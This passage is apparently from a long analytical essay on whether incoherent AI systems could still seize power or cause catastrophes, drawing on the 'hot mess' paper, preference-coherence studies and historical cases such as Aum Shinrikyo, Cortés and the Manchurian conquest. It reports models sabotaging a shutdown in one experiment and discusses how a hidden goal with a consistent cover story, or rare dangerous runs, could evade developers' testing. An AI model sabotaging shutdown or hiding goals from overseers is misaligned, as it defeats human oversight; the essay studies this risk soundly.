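| A twice, B eight times | 1.60 | 1.28 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| A twice, B three times, C three times, D twice | 1.60 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| A five times, B five times | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A nine times, B once | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.90 |

The models in the second and third rows are wrong equally often, but only one of them gives a particular wrong answer much more often than the rest. This calculation uses the Brier score. Hägele and colleagues mostly report a version based on another measure of error, but found the same general patterns with both.

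### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues ran the experiments in the summer of 2025 on Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. These models are now several generations old. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real programming problems, and questions such as whether the model would accept changes to its training objectives. The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question and, for the programming problems, recorded which automatic tests each solution passed.

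The clearest result was that error-incoherence was higher in groups of questions that a model reasoned about for longer on average, and in programming tasks that took more actions.

Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain this. The team therefore compared answers to the same question, splitting them at the median reasoning length. The two groups were about equally accurate, but errors were much more scattered in the group with longer reasoning. By contrast, giving a model a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

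Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate at every level of difficulty, but not always more coherent. Their error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed level or rose, though the rise was noisy. On the hardest questions, steady errors fell faster with size than scattered ones.

Hägele and colleagues also built an artificial test of goal pursuit, in which they trained small networks to imitate a program that steps downhill towards the lowest point of a mathematical landscape. Each network then took 2,048 steps on its own from thousands of starting points. Larger networks finished with less error, but bias fell much faster with size than variance did. The researchers concluded that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it consistently over a long sequence of steps.

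Averaging several answers had the opposite effect. When *E* answers from o4-mini were averaged, variance fell in proportion to 1/*E* while bias stayed the same. In the example with two answers of A and eight of B, averaging eight answers at a time would cut the variance from 0.32 to 0.04. Error-incoherence would drop from 0.2 to 0.03, but the squared bias would still be 1.28, so the model would be wrong more consistently. Hägele and colleagues add that averaging is impractical for many real-world actions, because nobody can reset the world and try again.

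### What does the measure leave out?

The paper drew strong criticism on the forum LessWrong. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a user called RobertM first objected that the paper measures incoherence by the size of a model's variance relative to its bias. A model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million would therefore score as extremely incoherent, even though it would hardly ever make an error. A broken model that always gives the same answer would score as perfectly coherent.

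The last row of the table has the same feature. When a question has only one possible wrong answer, error-incoherence on that question equals the model's accuracy. Suppose a model does what its developers want in 999 runs out of 1,000 and carefully carries out an attack in the other. Its error-incoherence is 0.999, which is close to the maximum. But the measure compares separate runs, so it cannot show whether the model pursued a single aim throughout the attack.

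A co-author of the paper replied that high variance and low bias would still be a much better position, since a goal that the model was not trained to pursue would be less consistent across copies and over time. That is right about plans that need many copies or many sessions, but it is much less reassuring about harm that a single run can do.

RobertM also argued that the conclusions went further than the data supported. In another family of models, Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly only on the hardest. He thought the artificial test was nearly irrelevant to misalignment, because the small networks had large biases from lack of ability, not from optimizing toward a different point. This is a serious objection, since the paper compares bias to the pursuit of a wrong goal, and a consistent error can just as easily come from ignorance.

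Another critic questioned the comparison between long and short reasoning about the same question. Perhaps, for many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the answers, while a long one can support several. The questions themselves would then make any model's answers vary more after long reasoning. The experiments cannot rule this out, and Hägele and colleagues state that they did not investigate the mechanism. If the critic is right, the pattern would still help predict how models fail on similar questions, but it would be weaker evidence that long reasoning makes a model lose track of its aim.

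In a first reply, one of the authors conceded that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and wrote that "cross-sample error-consistency" was a more precise name for what they had measured. They had not studied how many errors models make, or whether the errors within a single run are related. The author also agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the results "a piece of evidence" for their forecast of accidents and describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

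To prevent similar confusion, a commenter suggested distinguishing relative coherence, which is how well a system coordinates its parts compared with how well it could, from absolute coherence, which is how much it can coordinate at all. Google probably has less relative coherence than when it had fewer than ten employees, but it can coordinate far larger projects. The argument for AI takeover risk depends on absolute coherence.

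### How far can the trends be extended?

The authors kept their main claim. One argued that measurements on small AI systems often predict the behavior of much larger ones, because a model's overall error tends to fall along a regular curve as the model grows. That author therefore expected measured trends in the two kinds of error to be a better guide to superintelligence than thought experiments.

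This is a reasonable way to forecast when a trend is regular, but the direction of the trend with model size depended on how difficult the questions were. The trend with reasoning length is steadier, but it doesn't settle what future models will be like, because a task that requires long reasoning today may be easy for a later model, and error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions. The authors expect people to give better models longer and harder tasks. Whether errors become more scattered in practice would then depend on whether task difficulty grows faster than the models' ability.

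One argument for the paper's relevance is stronger than its critics allowed. A very capable AI with a fixed wrong goal would usually know which action best served that goal and take it, so its failures should be consistent. If capable models' failures are scattered instead, that is some evidence that they do not have such a goal. The commenter who made this argument considered the evidence extremely weak. RobertM replied that an AI hiding its goal would look friendly but incoherent during tests. It would behave as its developers wanted, and its few remaining errors would be ordinary mistakes.

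Hägele and colleagues identify a case in which the reassurance would fail. Part of a model's bias may come from a training objective that differs from what the developers intended. For example, a company might want an AI to recommend videos that people are glad to have watched, but reward it for the number of minutes watched. As the AI became more capable, it would depart less from its training objective, both on average and from run to run. But the gap between minutes watched and satisfaction would remain, and would eventually make up nearly all of the error. Hägele and colleagues believe their own tasks had no meaningful gap of this kind, so the experiments don't show how common such errors will be.

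Graham and colleagues reanalyzed the paper's raw data in 2026 and reported that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend. The table shows how both findings can be true. When a model improves from 50 to 90 percent accuracy, the chance that two of its runs agree rises from 50 to 82 percent, so it is more consistent in the ordinary sense, but its error-incoherence also rises, from 0.5 to 0.9.

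Graham and colleagues also argue that people often mistake ambiguity and indifference for incoherence. One example of ambiguity is an earlier experiment in which reasoning models were told to work through a series of problems and also to allow a shutdown. The models often sabotaged the shutdown, but they largely stopped when other researchers made clear that the shutdown took priority. Indifference can look like incoherence because a model without a preference still has to name an option if the question demands one. Graham and colleagues chose their 175 questions to avoid both problems, and the released models took the equivalent of only 1.06 different positions per question on average. But the questions were short and the models used no tools, so it remains unclear how consistent the models would be over days of work.

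### Do preferences become more coherent?

Separate research found that coherence rises more clearly with capability. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied the coherence of 23 models' preferences, using 500 descriptions of possible events such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed a model two descriptions at a time and required it to choose one. They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, because a model may pick whichever comes first.

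They then looked for a single set of values that would predict all of a model's choices. Each outcome *x* got an average value μ<sub>*x*</sub> and a spread σ<sub>*x*</sub>, and the predicted chance of choosing *x* over *y* was

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ<sub>*x*</sub> − μ<sub>*y*</sub>)/√(σ<sub>*x*</sub>² + σ<sub>*y*</sub>²))

where Φ converts a distance on the normal curve into a probability. If the parrot has an average value of 2, a free lunch has an average value of 1, and both have a spread of 1, the model should choose the parrot 76 percent of the time. The better one set of values predicts the choices, the more coherent the preferences are.

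The fit improved as models grew. Larger models were also more decisive and had fewer circular preferences. If a model chose between every pair of outcomes by coin toss, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would be circular. In the largest models, the share was below 1 percent.

Later tests confirmed part of this. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted values to the choices of seven newer models on four subjects. These values correctly predicted 94.4 percent of the choices left out of the fitting. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measured how well models avoided circular preferences, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.957 for a small Qwen3 model to 1.000 for a large Llama model and OpenAI's leading models.

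*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) used a stricter test and found more inconsistency than random variation could explain in every combination of model and dataset it tested. Suppose a model chooses a parrot over a lunch 70 percent of the time, and a lunch over a book 60 percent of the time. If these choices came from a single set of values plus random noise, the model should choose the parrot over the book at least 70 percent of the time. A rate of 65 percent would fail this test without creating a circle, since the parrot still usually beats the book. A model can therefore have almost no circular preferences and still lack one underlying ranking, so this finding doesn't necessarily contradict the results above. As the title indicates, several rankings predict the choices better than one does.

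Such a model would be harder to exploit with a money pump than the coffee drinker, but its priorities might still change with the situation. Graham and colleagues cite Trhlik and colleagues (2026), who found that the values a model expresses depend heavily on its task. Graham and colleagues also note that models at every level of capability often failed Ajayi and colleagues' test, which used gradually improved outcomes.

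The gap between preferences and behavior is more important. Zhou and Ackerman tried to use the preferences they had measured to get better work from the models. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) summarizes the outcome as no reliable effect. It also cites a comparison of models' stated preferences with their actual choices, which found only moderate coherence. A person who consistently says she would rather be fit than watch television, but exercises no more when fitness is the reward, has a coherent opinion but a weak motive. The rise in coherence that Mazeika and colleagues found is good evidence that larger models give more consistent answers about what they prefer, but much weaker evidence that they have the kind of lasting motive a planned seizure of power requires.

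### Would an inconsistent system repair itself?

Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged that the trend he saw might reverse, because a sufficiently intelligent system could examine its own behavior and make itself more coherent. He wondered whether people do something similar when they form organizations with a mission.

Grace has pointed out that an attempt to repair incoherent preferences can fail. She imagines a creature that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value them equally. Bananas, oranges and pears are now all equal, but apples are still better than bananas and worse than pears, so the preferences still form a circle. The creature could have broken the circle by deciding to prefer apples to pears instead.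 Grace guesses that useless repairs are less common than useful ones.

An AI that knew how to make itself more coherent might still choose not to. A commenter in the debate over the hot mess paper observed that an agent has limited effort, and may get more of what it wants by acting with a somewhat incoherent mind than by first making itself more coherent. An AI would have more reason to improve its coherence first if its goals required extreme precision or lasted for centuries.

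Training is a stronger pressure because it doesn't depend on the system noticing anything. AI companies reward models for finishing long tasks. A model that forgets its objective halfway through a ten-hour programming job fails, and training makes that behavior less likely. This improves execution coherence, and the rising time horizons that METR measures suggest that developers are succeeding. Circular preferences about fruit wouldn't reduce the model's reward on a programming job, so the same training wouldn't change them.

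Training on long tasks therefore tends to remove the inconsistencies that would make a long plan fail, while leaving many harmless ones in place. It doesn't necessarily give the model a lasting motive. A good contractor can build a school one year and a prison the next, working steadily on both without caring about either afterwards. A model trained on many separate tasks might similarly adopt each user's goal and drop it when the task ends. A coauthor of the hot mess paper defended it with a related point, that companies work very hard to reduce their models' total error but do little to influence how the remaining error divides into bias and variance.

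Training data can also make a model less consistent. Graham and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code gave the equivalent of about 2.4 positions per question. Training on examples with more detailed reasoning reduced this to about 1.9, still well above the figure for ordinary models. In another set of models, trained to give politically slanted answers about economics, mixing in harmless data restored consistency to its normal level. The researchers tried only a few such changes, but the results suggest that the inconsistency of these models comes from narrow training rather than from misalignment itself.

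### Hidden goals in developers' risk assessments

Developers already use a lack of coherence as evidence of safety. In its 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, Anthropic judged the risk to be very low but not completely negligible. One reason was its moderate confidence that the model had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals. Another was that the model could not reliably carry out complicated sabotage undetected.

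The first reason is a good reason to doubt that the model would undermine its developers over many sessions, since that would take a goal that kept coming back. It is a weaker reason to rule out rare behavior. If a model pursued a dangerous goal in one run out of 1,000, a test of 100 runs would miss it about 90 percent of the time. Developers would need about 3,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, and they would still have to recognize it. When a goal appears this rarely, safety depends more on what the model can do in a single run and on whether anyone is watching.

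A very consistent hidden goal could also escape detection. Sohl-Dickstein argued that ordinary incoherence would be obvious at every stage of development, whereas a supercoherent AI might seem cooperative until its interests conflicted with people's. Tests are therefore most likely to find goals between these extremes, which appear often enough for people to notice but not so consistently that the model always hides them.

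Models that researchers misalign on purpose may make detection look easier than it is. When Graham and colleagues asked the model trained on insecure code whether it had goals that its developers didn't intend, it claimed in one run to strive for maximum power and influence, and in another to want to make the world a better place, even if that meant breaking the rules. An investigator who asked several times would soon become suspicious, but a model with one hidden goal and a consistent cover story would give the same innocent answer every time.

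## How much harm have inconsistent people and small groups done?

Sohl-Dickstein's theory begins with the observation that people are clever but inconsistent. Several readers of his essay replied that people are nevertheless a disaster for many other species. As an argument, the reply runs like this:

1. People contradict themselves, change their aims and undermine their own plans.
2. They dominate other species all the same, including species that behave far more consistently.
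3. A stronger party can therefore be inconsistent and still do enormous harm to a weaker one.

A powerful agent can harm a weaker one even if it is the less coherent of the two. One reader gave the example of an amoeba, which may make better use of its few options than a person makes of hers, but which she can still kill by pouring bleach down the drain. The reader thought that anyone who takes comfort in the inconsistency of powerful AIs is implicitly assuming otherwise. A more modest assumption is that inconsistency makes a powerful agent less dangerous than its power alone would suggest, but this is of little use without an estimate of how much less.

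The argument refutes a stronger claim than Sohl-Dickstein made. He forecast industrial accidents, and bleach in a drain is more like an accident than a conquest. The eradication of smallpox is a better example for his critics. The World Health Organization began an intensified campaign against the virus in 1967, and the last natural infection occurred ten years later. The campaign was deliberate and kept to one goal for a decade, although the people who ran it were presumably as inconsistent as anyone else in the rest of their lives.

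The second premise is also open to doubt, because Sohl-Dickstein's raters may have mistaken simple behavior for coherent behavior. Another reader pointed out that an oak tree in a box would never pull a lever to release water, however dry it got. If coherence means using what is available to reach a goal, people are more coherent than oak trees, which may be partly why they dominate. But the conclusion doesn't depend on this ranking, because people were coherent enough to dominate wherever they rank. Kokotajlo wrote in the same discussion that he was planning for AIs that are about as much of a hot mess as humans, at least at first.

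A better reply is that human power is collective and took many generations to build. A person alone in a forest without tools is in danger from wolves. The smallpox campaign relied on a vaccine that dated from the 1790s and on the cooperation of rival governments. Human dominance therefore shows that a species of inconsistent individuals can become very powerful, but not that one such individual can.

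This is right about how people gained their power, but it is less reassuring about AI. A language model starts with much of the knowledge that people took generations to write down, and a company can run thousands of copies of it at once, though the copies would still have to work together. Serious harm also doesn't always take many people or much planning. The Polynesians who settled New Zealand around 1300 probably numbered no more than a few thousand when they hunted the moa, a group of giant flightless birds, to extinction. They were presumably just hunting for food, and the extinction took less than two centuries.

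### What does inconsistency cost a person?

We can learn little from the record of a whole species about how much inconsistency holds back an individual. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) measured the consistency of people's choices and compared it with their wealth. They recruited 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, a participant divided points between a blue account and a red one, and the relative price of blue and red points changed from round to round. The computer then picked one account at random, and only the points in that account counted.

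Suppose a woman has 100 tokens to spend in each round. In the first round, a blue point costs one token and a red point costs two. She buys 20 blue and 40 red, which uses her whole budget, though 40 blue and 20 red would have cost only 80. In the second round, the prices are swapped. She buys 40 blue and 20 red, again for 100 tokens, though 20 blue and 40 red would have cost only 80. In each round she passed up a cheaper combination that she chose in the other round, so no fixed ranking of the combinations explains both choices.

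Choi and colleagues scored such contradictions by calculating how much a person's budgets would have to shrink for the contradictions to disappear. In the example, each budget would have to shrink from 100 to 80, which gives a score of 0.8. A perfectly consistent person scores 1. The average score was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12 percent on average. Participants who were younger, were more educated or had higher incomes scored somewhat higher.

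They then looked at the wealth of 517 households, leaving out pensions. Households had about 18 percent more wealth when the person in charge of their finances scored one standard deviation higher, which is around 17,000 euros for a household with the median wealth of 93,000 euros. The comparison controlled for income, education, occupation and family structure. The result hardly changed after also controlling for past income, willingness to take risks, conscientiousness or how long people expected to live.

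This is still a correlation, and a fairly loose one. All the factors in the main comparison together explained less than a fifth of the variation in wealth, so an inconsistent person could easily be rich. A high score also doesn't guarantee good judgment. Someone who always puts everything into the blue account scores a perfect 1, even though she gets far fewer points whenever blue is expensive. Adding a stricter score that penalizes this did not improve predictions of wealth.

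Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, searched the psychological and economic literature for evidence that incoherence harms people. They found 107 articles on money pumps and circular preferences, but none documented a person being continually exploited in this way.

They also looked at preference reversals. Many people choose a ticket that will probably win a small prize over one that might win a large prize, but put a higher price on the second. A trader could sell such a person the second ticket for $5, swap it for the first, which she prefers, and buy that back for the $3 she says it is worth, leaving her $2 poorer with no ticket. Of 1,036 articles, only four tested whether anyone lost money like this. People learned quickly in those experiments, and in one of them the rate of reversals fell from 33 percent to below 5 percent after nine rounds.

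Arkes and colleagues then asked roughly 1,000 researchers for examples of incoherence making people poorer, less healthy or less accurate in their beliefs. They received ten suggestions and thought only one deserved a closer look. They add that this lack of evidence doesn't show incoherence is harmless, since many researchers may have thought the harm too obvious to test. They ran the survey in 2011, before Choi and colleagues published their Dutch study, and their article doesn't discuss it.

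The two findings are compatible if inconsistency is mostly a symptom of other errors. Choi and colleagues note that contradictory choices can come from miscalculation, slips of the hand or crude rules of thumb. Someone who misreads a graph in an experiment may also misread a mortgage offer, and would then lose money without anyone exploiting their contradictions. The speed of feedback may also matter, because people who lose a dollar in every round soon notice, while someone who chooses the wrong mortgage may not find out for twenty years. A trial that trained people to choose more consistently and then followed their savings could show whether inconsistency itself loses people money. Until then, the evidence suggests that inconsistency is a moderate handicap, which people can often reduce where it does the most harm.

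Some choices look inconsistent but don't disadvantage the person making them. Arkes and colleagues borrow an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a polite dinner guest leaves the last apple in the basket but takes one when there are two. His choices break a standard rule of consistency, because adding a second apple shouldn't make him switch from taking nothing to taking an apple. But he is following the same simple rule of manners in both cases.

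Consistency also does little to make beliefs true. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked 125 academics, nearly all economists, about screening for prostate cancer. Arkes and colleagues report that the correlation between the consistency and accuracy of a person's estimates was zero, and that the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. Consistent false beliefs can be deadly when powerful people hold them. Arkes and colleagues give the example of the South African government under Thabo Mbeki, which doubted that HIV causes AIDS and delayed a treatment program. By one estimate, the delay led to about 330,000 deaths. The government's belief was false but consistent, and a less consistent government that provided the treatment anyway would have done much less harm.

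### A deluded cult with nerve gas

Household wealth is a poor guide to how much damage someone could do on purpose. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is one of the most informative cases of deliberate harm. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, taught that an apocalyptic war was coming. In 1990 he and 24 followers ran for parliament, and all lost. The cult, whose members had already murdered a lawyer and his family, then turned to weapons of mass destruction.

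Aum Shinrikyo's projects were erratic. Members bought a Russian military helicopter, looked for uranium on a sheep station in Australia, and wore electrode caps that were supposed to match their brain waves to those of their leader, Shoko Asahara. Over several years they also tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in and around Tokyo. As far as anyone knows, these attacks killed nobody.

In June 1994, members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto, targeting judges who were about to rule on a land dispute. The judges survived, but seven other people died, an eighth died years later, and hundreds fell ill. The police at first suspected a local man. In March 1995, five members released sarin on rush-hour trains in the Tokyo subway. The death toll is usually put at 13, and more than 5,000 people sought treatment, many of them frightened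 rather than poisoned.

Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) studied the cult for the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, and interviewed former leaders in prison. They explain the difference between the two programs partly by arguing that chemical weapons are more accessible to such groups than biological ones. Skill also mattered, because published knowledge doesn't replace practical experience. The cult's strict hierarchy made it easy to start and fund both programs, but it distorted how members developed the weapons and judged their progress. The police put pressure on the cult only intermittently, so it could fail repeatedly and keep going. Danzig and colleagues stress that its members persisted and had some success despite bizarre ideas, wasted resources and many failures. They compare the danger from groups like this to Russian roulette, in which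 empty chambers don't make the loaded one any less dangerous.

This history is reassuring in that the cult killed far fewer people than it wanted to. It improvised the subway attack within days, hoping to disrupt a police raid, and used a weak batch of sarin made in a hurry. The police raided its buildings two days later anyway. A calmer and better organized group with the same money might have waited and killed thousands. Such cases also attract attention because they are rare, and most groups that expect the end of the world never attack anyone.

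The attackers' disorder limited the harm but didn't prevent it. The subway attack killed people and seriously injured dozens, which probably puts it above California's threshold for catastrophic risk, though far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The attackers needed competent chemistry and a willingness to kill that lasted a few years, but they didn't need most of their projects to succeed.

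The failure of the biological program is limited evidence about coherence, because the main obstacle may have been a lack of skill. An AI as erratic as Asahara but with expert knowledge of biology would not face that obstacle. It would still need people or machines to do the physical work, which would give others a chance to notice.

### Small, divided expeditions that took over empires

Aum Shinrikyo never came close to ruling Japan, but other small groups have seized lasting power. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Kokotajlo examined the European conquests of the early sixteenth century. He concluded that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region quickly, even if it starts with a tiny share of the world's resources, has only moderately better technology and strategy, knows little about the region and is internally divided. If so, he argued,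 a takeover by an AI with modest advantages is less far-fetched than it sounds.

| Leader | His own force | Quarrels on his own side | What helped him locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés in Mexico, 1519–1521 | About 500 soldiers at first | Fought a larger Spanish force that came to arrest him | Smallpox, and many thousands of allied warriors |
| Francisco Pizarro in Peru, from 1532 | 168 men when he captured the emperor | Later went to war with his partner, Diego de Almagro | An epidemic and a civil war among the Incas |
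| Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean, 1507–1515 | Roughly 500 to somewhat over 1,000 men | Captains deserted him, and the outgoing viceroy jailed him | Rivalries between local rulers |

Cortés's campaign against the Aztecs shows that a conquest can succeed despite great disorder. He had sailed against the orders of the governor of Cuba, and he could speak to the Aztecs only through interpreters. When the governor's troops landed to arrest him, Cortés left the Aztec capital, defeated them and persuaded most of them to join him. While he was away, his deputy massacred people at a religious festival, and the city rose against the Spaniards, who lost hundreds of men as they fled. Cortés came back the next year with fresh troops and a huge allied army, and took the city in August 1521.

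The expedition had little consistency between its members and understood little about the country it was in. But nearly all its members shared a broad motive, the desire for wealth and status, and their leader pursued it for more than two years. This fits the earlier conclusion that a planned seizure of power needs a lasting motive and adequate execution, while much else can be inconsistent.

Historians object that the story of a few hundred men overthrowing an empire leaves out most of the people who did it. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Matthew Restall emphasizes the native warriors who fought beside the Spaniards and vastly outnumbered them. The people of Tlaxcala, old enemies of the Aztecs, had their own reasons to join the war. Smallpox arrived in 1520 and killed a large part of the population, including the new Aztec emperor. After readers pressed him on disease,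 Kokotajlo added a caveat that such takeovers may be possible only in times of chaos and disruption.

The objection about disease is strong for Mexico and Peru, but the Portuguese brought no comparable epidemic to the Indian Ocean. However, Afonso conquered much less. He seized ports such as Goa and Malacca, which let Portugal dominate important sea routes, but left the large inland states alone.

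Cortés's reliance on allies weakens the claim that a tiny force can beat an empire on its own, but it doesn't make the precedent reassuring. He could draw on the power of people who thought they were using him against a worse enemy, and governments or companies in a bitter rivalry might make a similar bargain with an AI. His own side's quarrels also mattered less because the defenders were divided. Whether an inconsistent AI could gain power may depend as much on how well people coordinate against it as on how consistent it is.

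Famous conquests are also a biased sample, and anyone who looked only at Cortés and Pizarro would greatly overestimate the odds that such ventures succeed. Pánfilo de Narváez, who commanded the force that failed to arrest Cortés, later led an expedition to Florida. About 300 men marched inland in 1528, and only four of the expedition's members are known to have reached Mexico, eight years later. But expeditions kept sailing after others had failed, and the few that succeeded changed the fate of millions of people.

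The conquerors also didn't need to settle their differences afterwards to succeed. In Peru, Pizarro's side executed Almagro in 1538, and Almagro's followers murdered Pizarro three years later, but the Spanish crown still ruled the country until the 1820s.

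## How did inconsistent organizations and states gain power?

The Spanish conquest of Peru showed that an organization can keep power even while its members fight each other for it. An organization can also be less consistent than any of its members, because they may want incompatible things and nobody may be able to settle the disagreement.

### Running a company without agreeing on its goals

Economists have often treated a company as one person who maximizes profit. Richard Cyert and James March rejected this view in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). Augier's *Cyert, March and the Carnegie School* (2009) traces their work to a wider complaint that standard economics paid too little attention to the institutional and mental limits on what people do.

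Cyert and March describe a company as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders and suppliers who want different things from it and never fully agree on what it is for. The company can act anyway because its members leave most of their conflicts unresolved. Each department handles its own part of a problem. Each goal is a target level, such as a certain market share, so a decision only has to be good enough. Managers also attend to one goal at a time, usually the one in trouble, so they rarely have to weigh one goal against another.

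Suppose a furniture company wants to sell at least 1,000 chairs a month, keep no more than 300 unsold chairs in its warehouse and make a profit of at least 5 percent. In January it sells only 900 chairs, so the managers offer them in 20 colors instead of eight. Sales recover, but by April the warehouse holds 500 chairs in assorted colors. The managers go back to eight colors and sell off the other colors at a discount. By July profit has fallen to 3 percent, so they raise prices, and sales drop below 1,000 again.

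In January the managers let inventory grow to help sales, and in April they gave up some sales to reduce inventory. No fixed ranking of the goals explains both decisions, and each reversal costs money. The company can afford these reversals as long as it has what Cyert and March call organizational slack, meaning more resources than it needs to keep the members of the coalition from leaving.

The evidence for the theory is mixed. One of Cyert and March's models used a few simple rules to predict most of a department store's prices to the cent, which supports the idea that routines drive much of what companies do. The idea that managers attend to goals one at a time had less support. Almost fifty years later, Hu (2012) noted in *A Behavioral Perspective on Attention Allocation Among Multiple Goals* that empirical studies of how organizations divide their attention had covered at most two goals.

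### Consistent voters and circular votes

A group can be inconsistent even if every member is perfectly consistent. The French mathematician Condorcet described this problem in 1785. It can happen, for example, when three directors run a company by majority vote and compare two options at a time.

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Build a factory | Buy a competitor | Open a laboratory | Close the company |
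| Ben | Buy a competitor | Open a laboratory | Build a factory | Close the company |
| Clara | Open a laboratory | Build a factory | Buy a competitor | Close the company |

Anna and Clara prefer the factory to the competitor. Anna and Ben prefer the competitor to the laboratory. Ben and Clara prefer the laboratory to the factory. The board's preferences are therefore circular, although no individual director's are.

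Whoever decides the order of the votes can choose the result. If the board first votes between the factory and the competitor, the factory wins but then loses to the laboratory. A chair who wanted the factory would start with the vote between the competitor and the laboratory. The competitor would win that vote and then lose to the factory.

The board's preferences are circular, like the coffee drinker's, but only about how to use the company's money. All three directors would vote against closing the company and would accept another $10 million, since it would help pay for any of their plans. The same could be true of an AI with conflicting motives, or of AI copies with different aims, if the same resources would serve them all. The agreement could still break down if the directors distrusted one another. Ben might turn down the $10 million if he expected Anna to control it.

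### Conquests that the capital did not order

Governments have gained whole countries without deciding to. In *Inadvertent Expansion* (2025), the political scientist Nicholas Anderson studies cases in which soldiers, officials, traders or explorers on the edge of an empire seized territory without permission from the leaders in the capital. The expansion was inadvertent only for the leaders, since the people who carried it out acted deliberately.

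Anderson collected 258 cases between 1816 and 2014 in which a great power took foreign territory by force or pressure and meant to keep it. He tried to find out who had ordered each one, which was often difficult, partly because historians write that "Russia" or "Japan" acquired a territory without saying who did. He counted a case as intentional if the head of government or a senior minister had approved it in advance, and as inadvertent if a primary source or at least two secondary sources showed that no such leader had. Of the 251 cases he could classify, 55 (22 percent) were inadvertent. These range from small Pacific islands to the Punjab, and Britain and France account for 39 of them.

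Delegating a task is risky when agents know more than their leaders and want something different. Distance made this risk worse. When a Russian explorer annexed the Amur region in 1850, a message sent from Saint Petersburg took at least five months to get a reply. The British colonial secretary complained of one of his officials, "I cannot really control him without a telegraph," shortly before that official started a war with the Zulu kingdom.

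Anderson's data support the colonial secretary's view. Only 8 percent of the acquisitions were inadvertent where the territory had a telegraph station, compared with 38 percent where it had none. The difference shrank to 23 percentage points when he accounted for the year, the distance from the capital and several other factors.

Leaders could have handed the territory back, and sometimes did, but Anderson gives three reasons why they often kept it. Their agents had already borne much of the expense and loss of life. The public and the political opposition tended to side with the agents. Leaders also feared that a retreat would make the country look weak. Agents exploited this. Before Cecil Rhodes occupied what became Rhodesia, he recruited young men from influential families so that the government in London would feel obliged to rescue them if anything went wrong.

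The main reason for refusing was the danger of war or economic isolation. For example, Russia gave up the Ili region in 1881, after occupying it for almost ten years, because its leaders feared a war with China.

The 22 percent is a share of successful attempts only. Anderson left out failed attempts because they are hard to find in the historical record. If half of all intentional attempts succeeded but only a tenth of unauthorized ones did, there would have been 392 intentional attempts and 550 unauthorized ones, and acting without orders would have been a poor way to gain territory. However, embarrassed leaders sometimes concealed what had happened, so the true number of unauthorized successes may be higher than 55. The data show that disunited states made dozens of lasting conquests through unauthorized action, but not that any one attempt was likely to succeed.

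Great powers have rarely conquered territory since 1945, and Anderson found no inadvertent conquests by them after the 1930s. Smaller states still make inadvertent conquests. Anderson cites data suggesting that armed forces may have acted without orders from their civilian superiors in about a fifth of attempted conquests since 1950.

### How two officers took Manchuria

The most recent of the 55 cases is the Japanese conquest of Manchuria, a region of northeastern China with about 30 million people. In 1931 the Kwantung Army, a Japanese force of 10,400, guarded a railway and a small leased territory there. According to Anderson, Prime Minister Wakatsuki Reijiro and most of his cabinet wanted to settle disputes with China by negotiation. Two Kwantung Army officers, Ishiwara Kanji and Itagaki Seishiro, wanted to occupy the whole region. Ishiwara expected an apocalyptic war with the West and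 thought Japan would need Manchuria's resources to fight it.

The cabinet had little control over the officers. The armed forces answered to the emperor under the constitution, and field officers had a traditional right to plan and run operations without civilian interference. Manchuria had a telegraph, but much of Tokyo's news came from the Kwantung Army itself or from railway managers who sympathized with it.

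Serious planning began in July 1929. The local Chinese army had about 250,000 soldiers, so the plotters relied on surprise and linked their operations so that each would set off the next. They failed to keep the plot secret. On September 4, 1931, the Foreign Ministry received a telegram warning of a plot, and a week later the emperor questioned the war minister about discipline in the army. On September 15 the War Ministry sent a general to stop any such plans.

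An accomplice in Tokyo warned Itagaki that the general was coming. The plotters moved the attack up from September 27 to September 18, the day the general was due to arrive. Itagaki arranged for him to spend the evening at a restaurant, where the general passed out.

A few hours later, a lieutenant set off an explosion on the railway near the city of Mukden. The army blamed Chinese soldiers and attacked their barracks. The Chinese commander had told his men not to resist the Japanese, and a garrison of up to 10,000 fell within hours. The cabinet met at eight the next morning and agreed to contain the fighting. By three in the afternoon the army held Mukden and Changchun, the city at the northern end of the line. The war minister did not send the cabinet's order until six.

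Ministers feared that the Soviet Union would intervene and other countries would impose sanctions. As weeks passed and neither happened, they found it harder to argue for withdrawal. The press and the public cheered the army on. Nationalist officers planned to murder the prime minister in a coup. The cabinet fell in December, its successor accepted the conquest, and in March 1932 Manchuria became a Japanese puppet state. Ishiwara received a medal and an early promotion.

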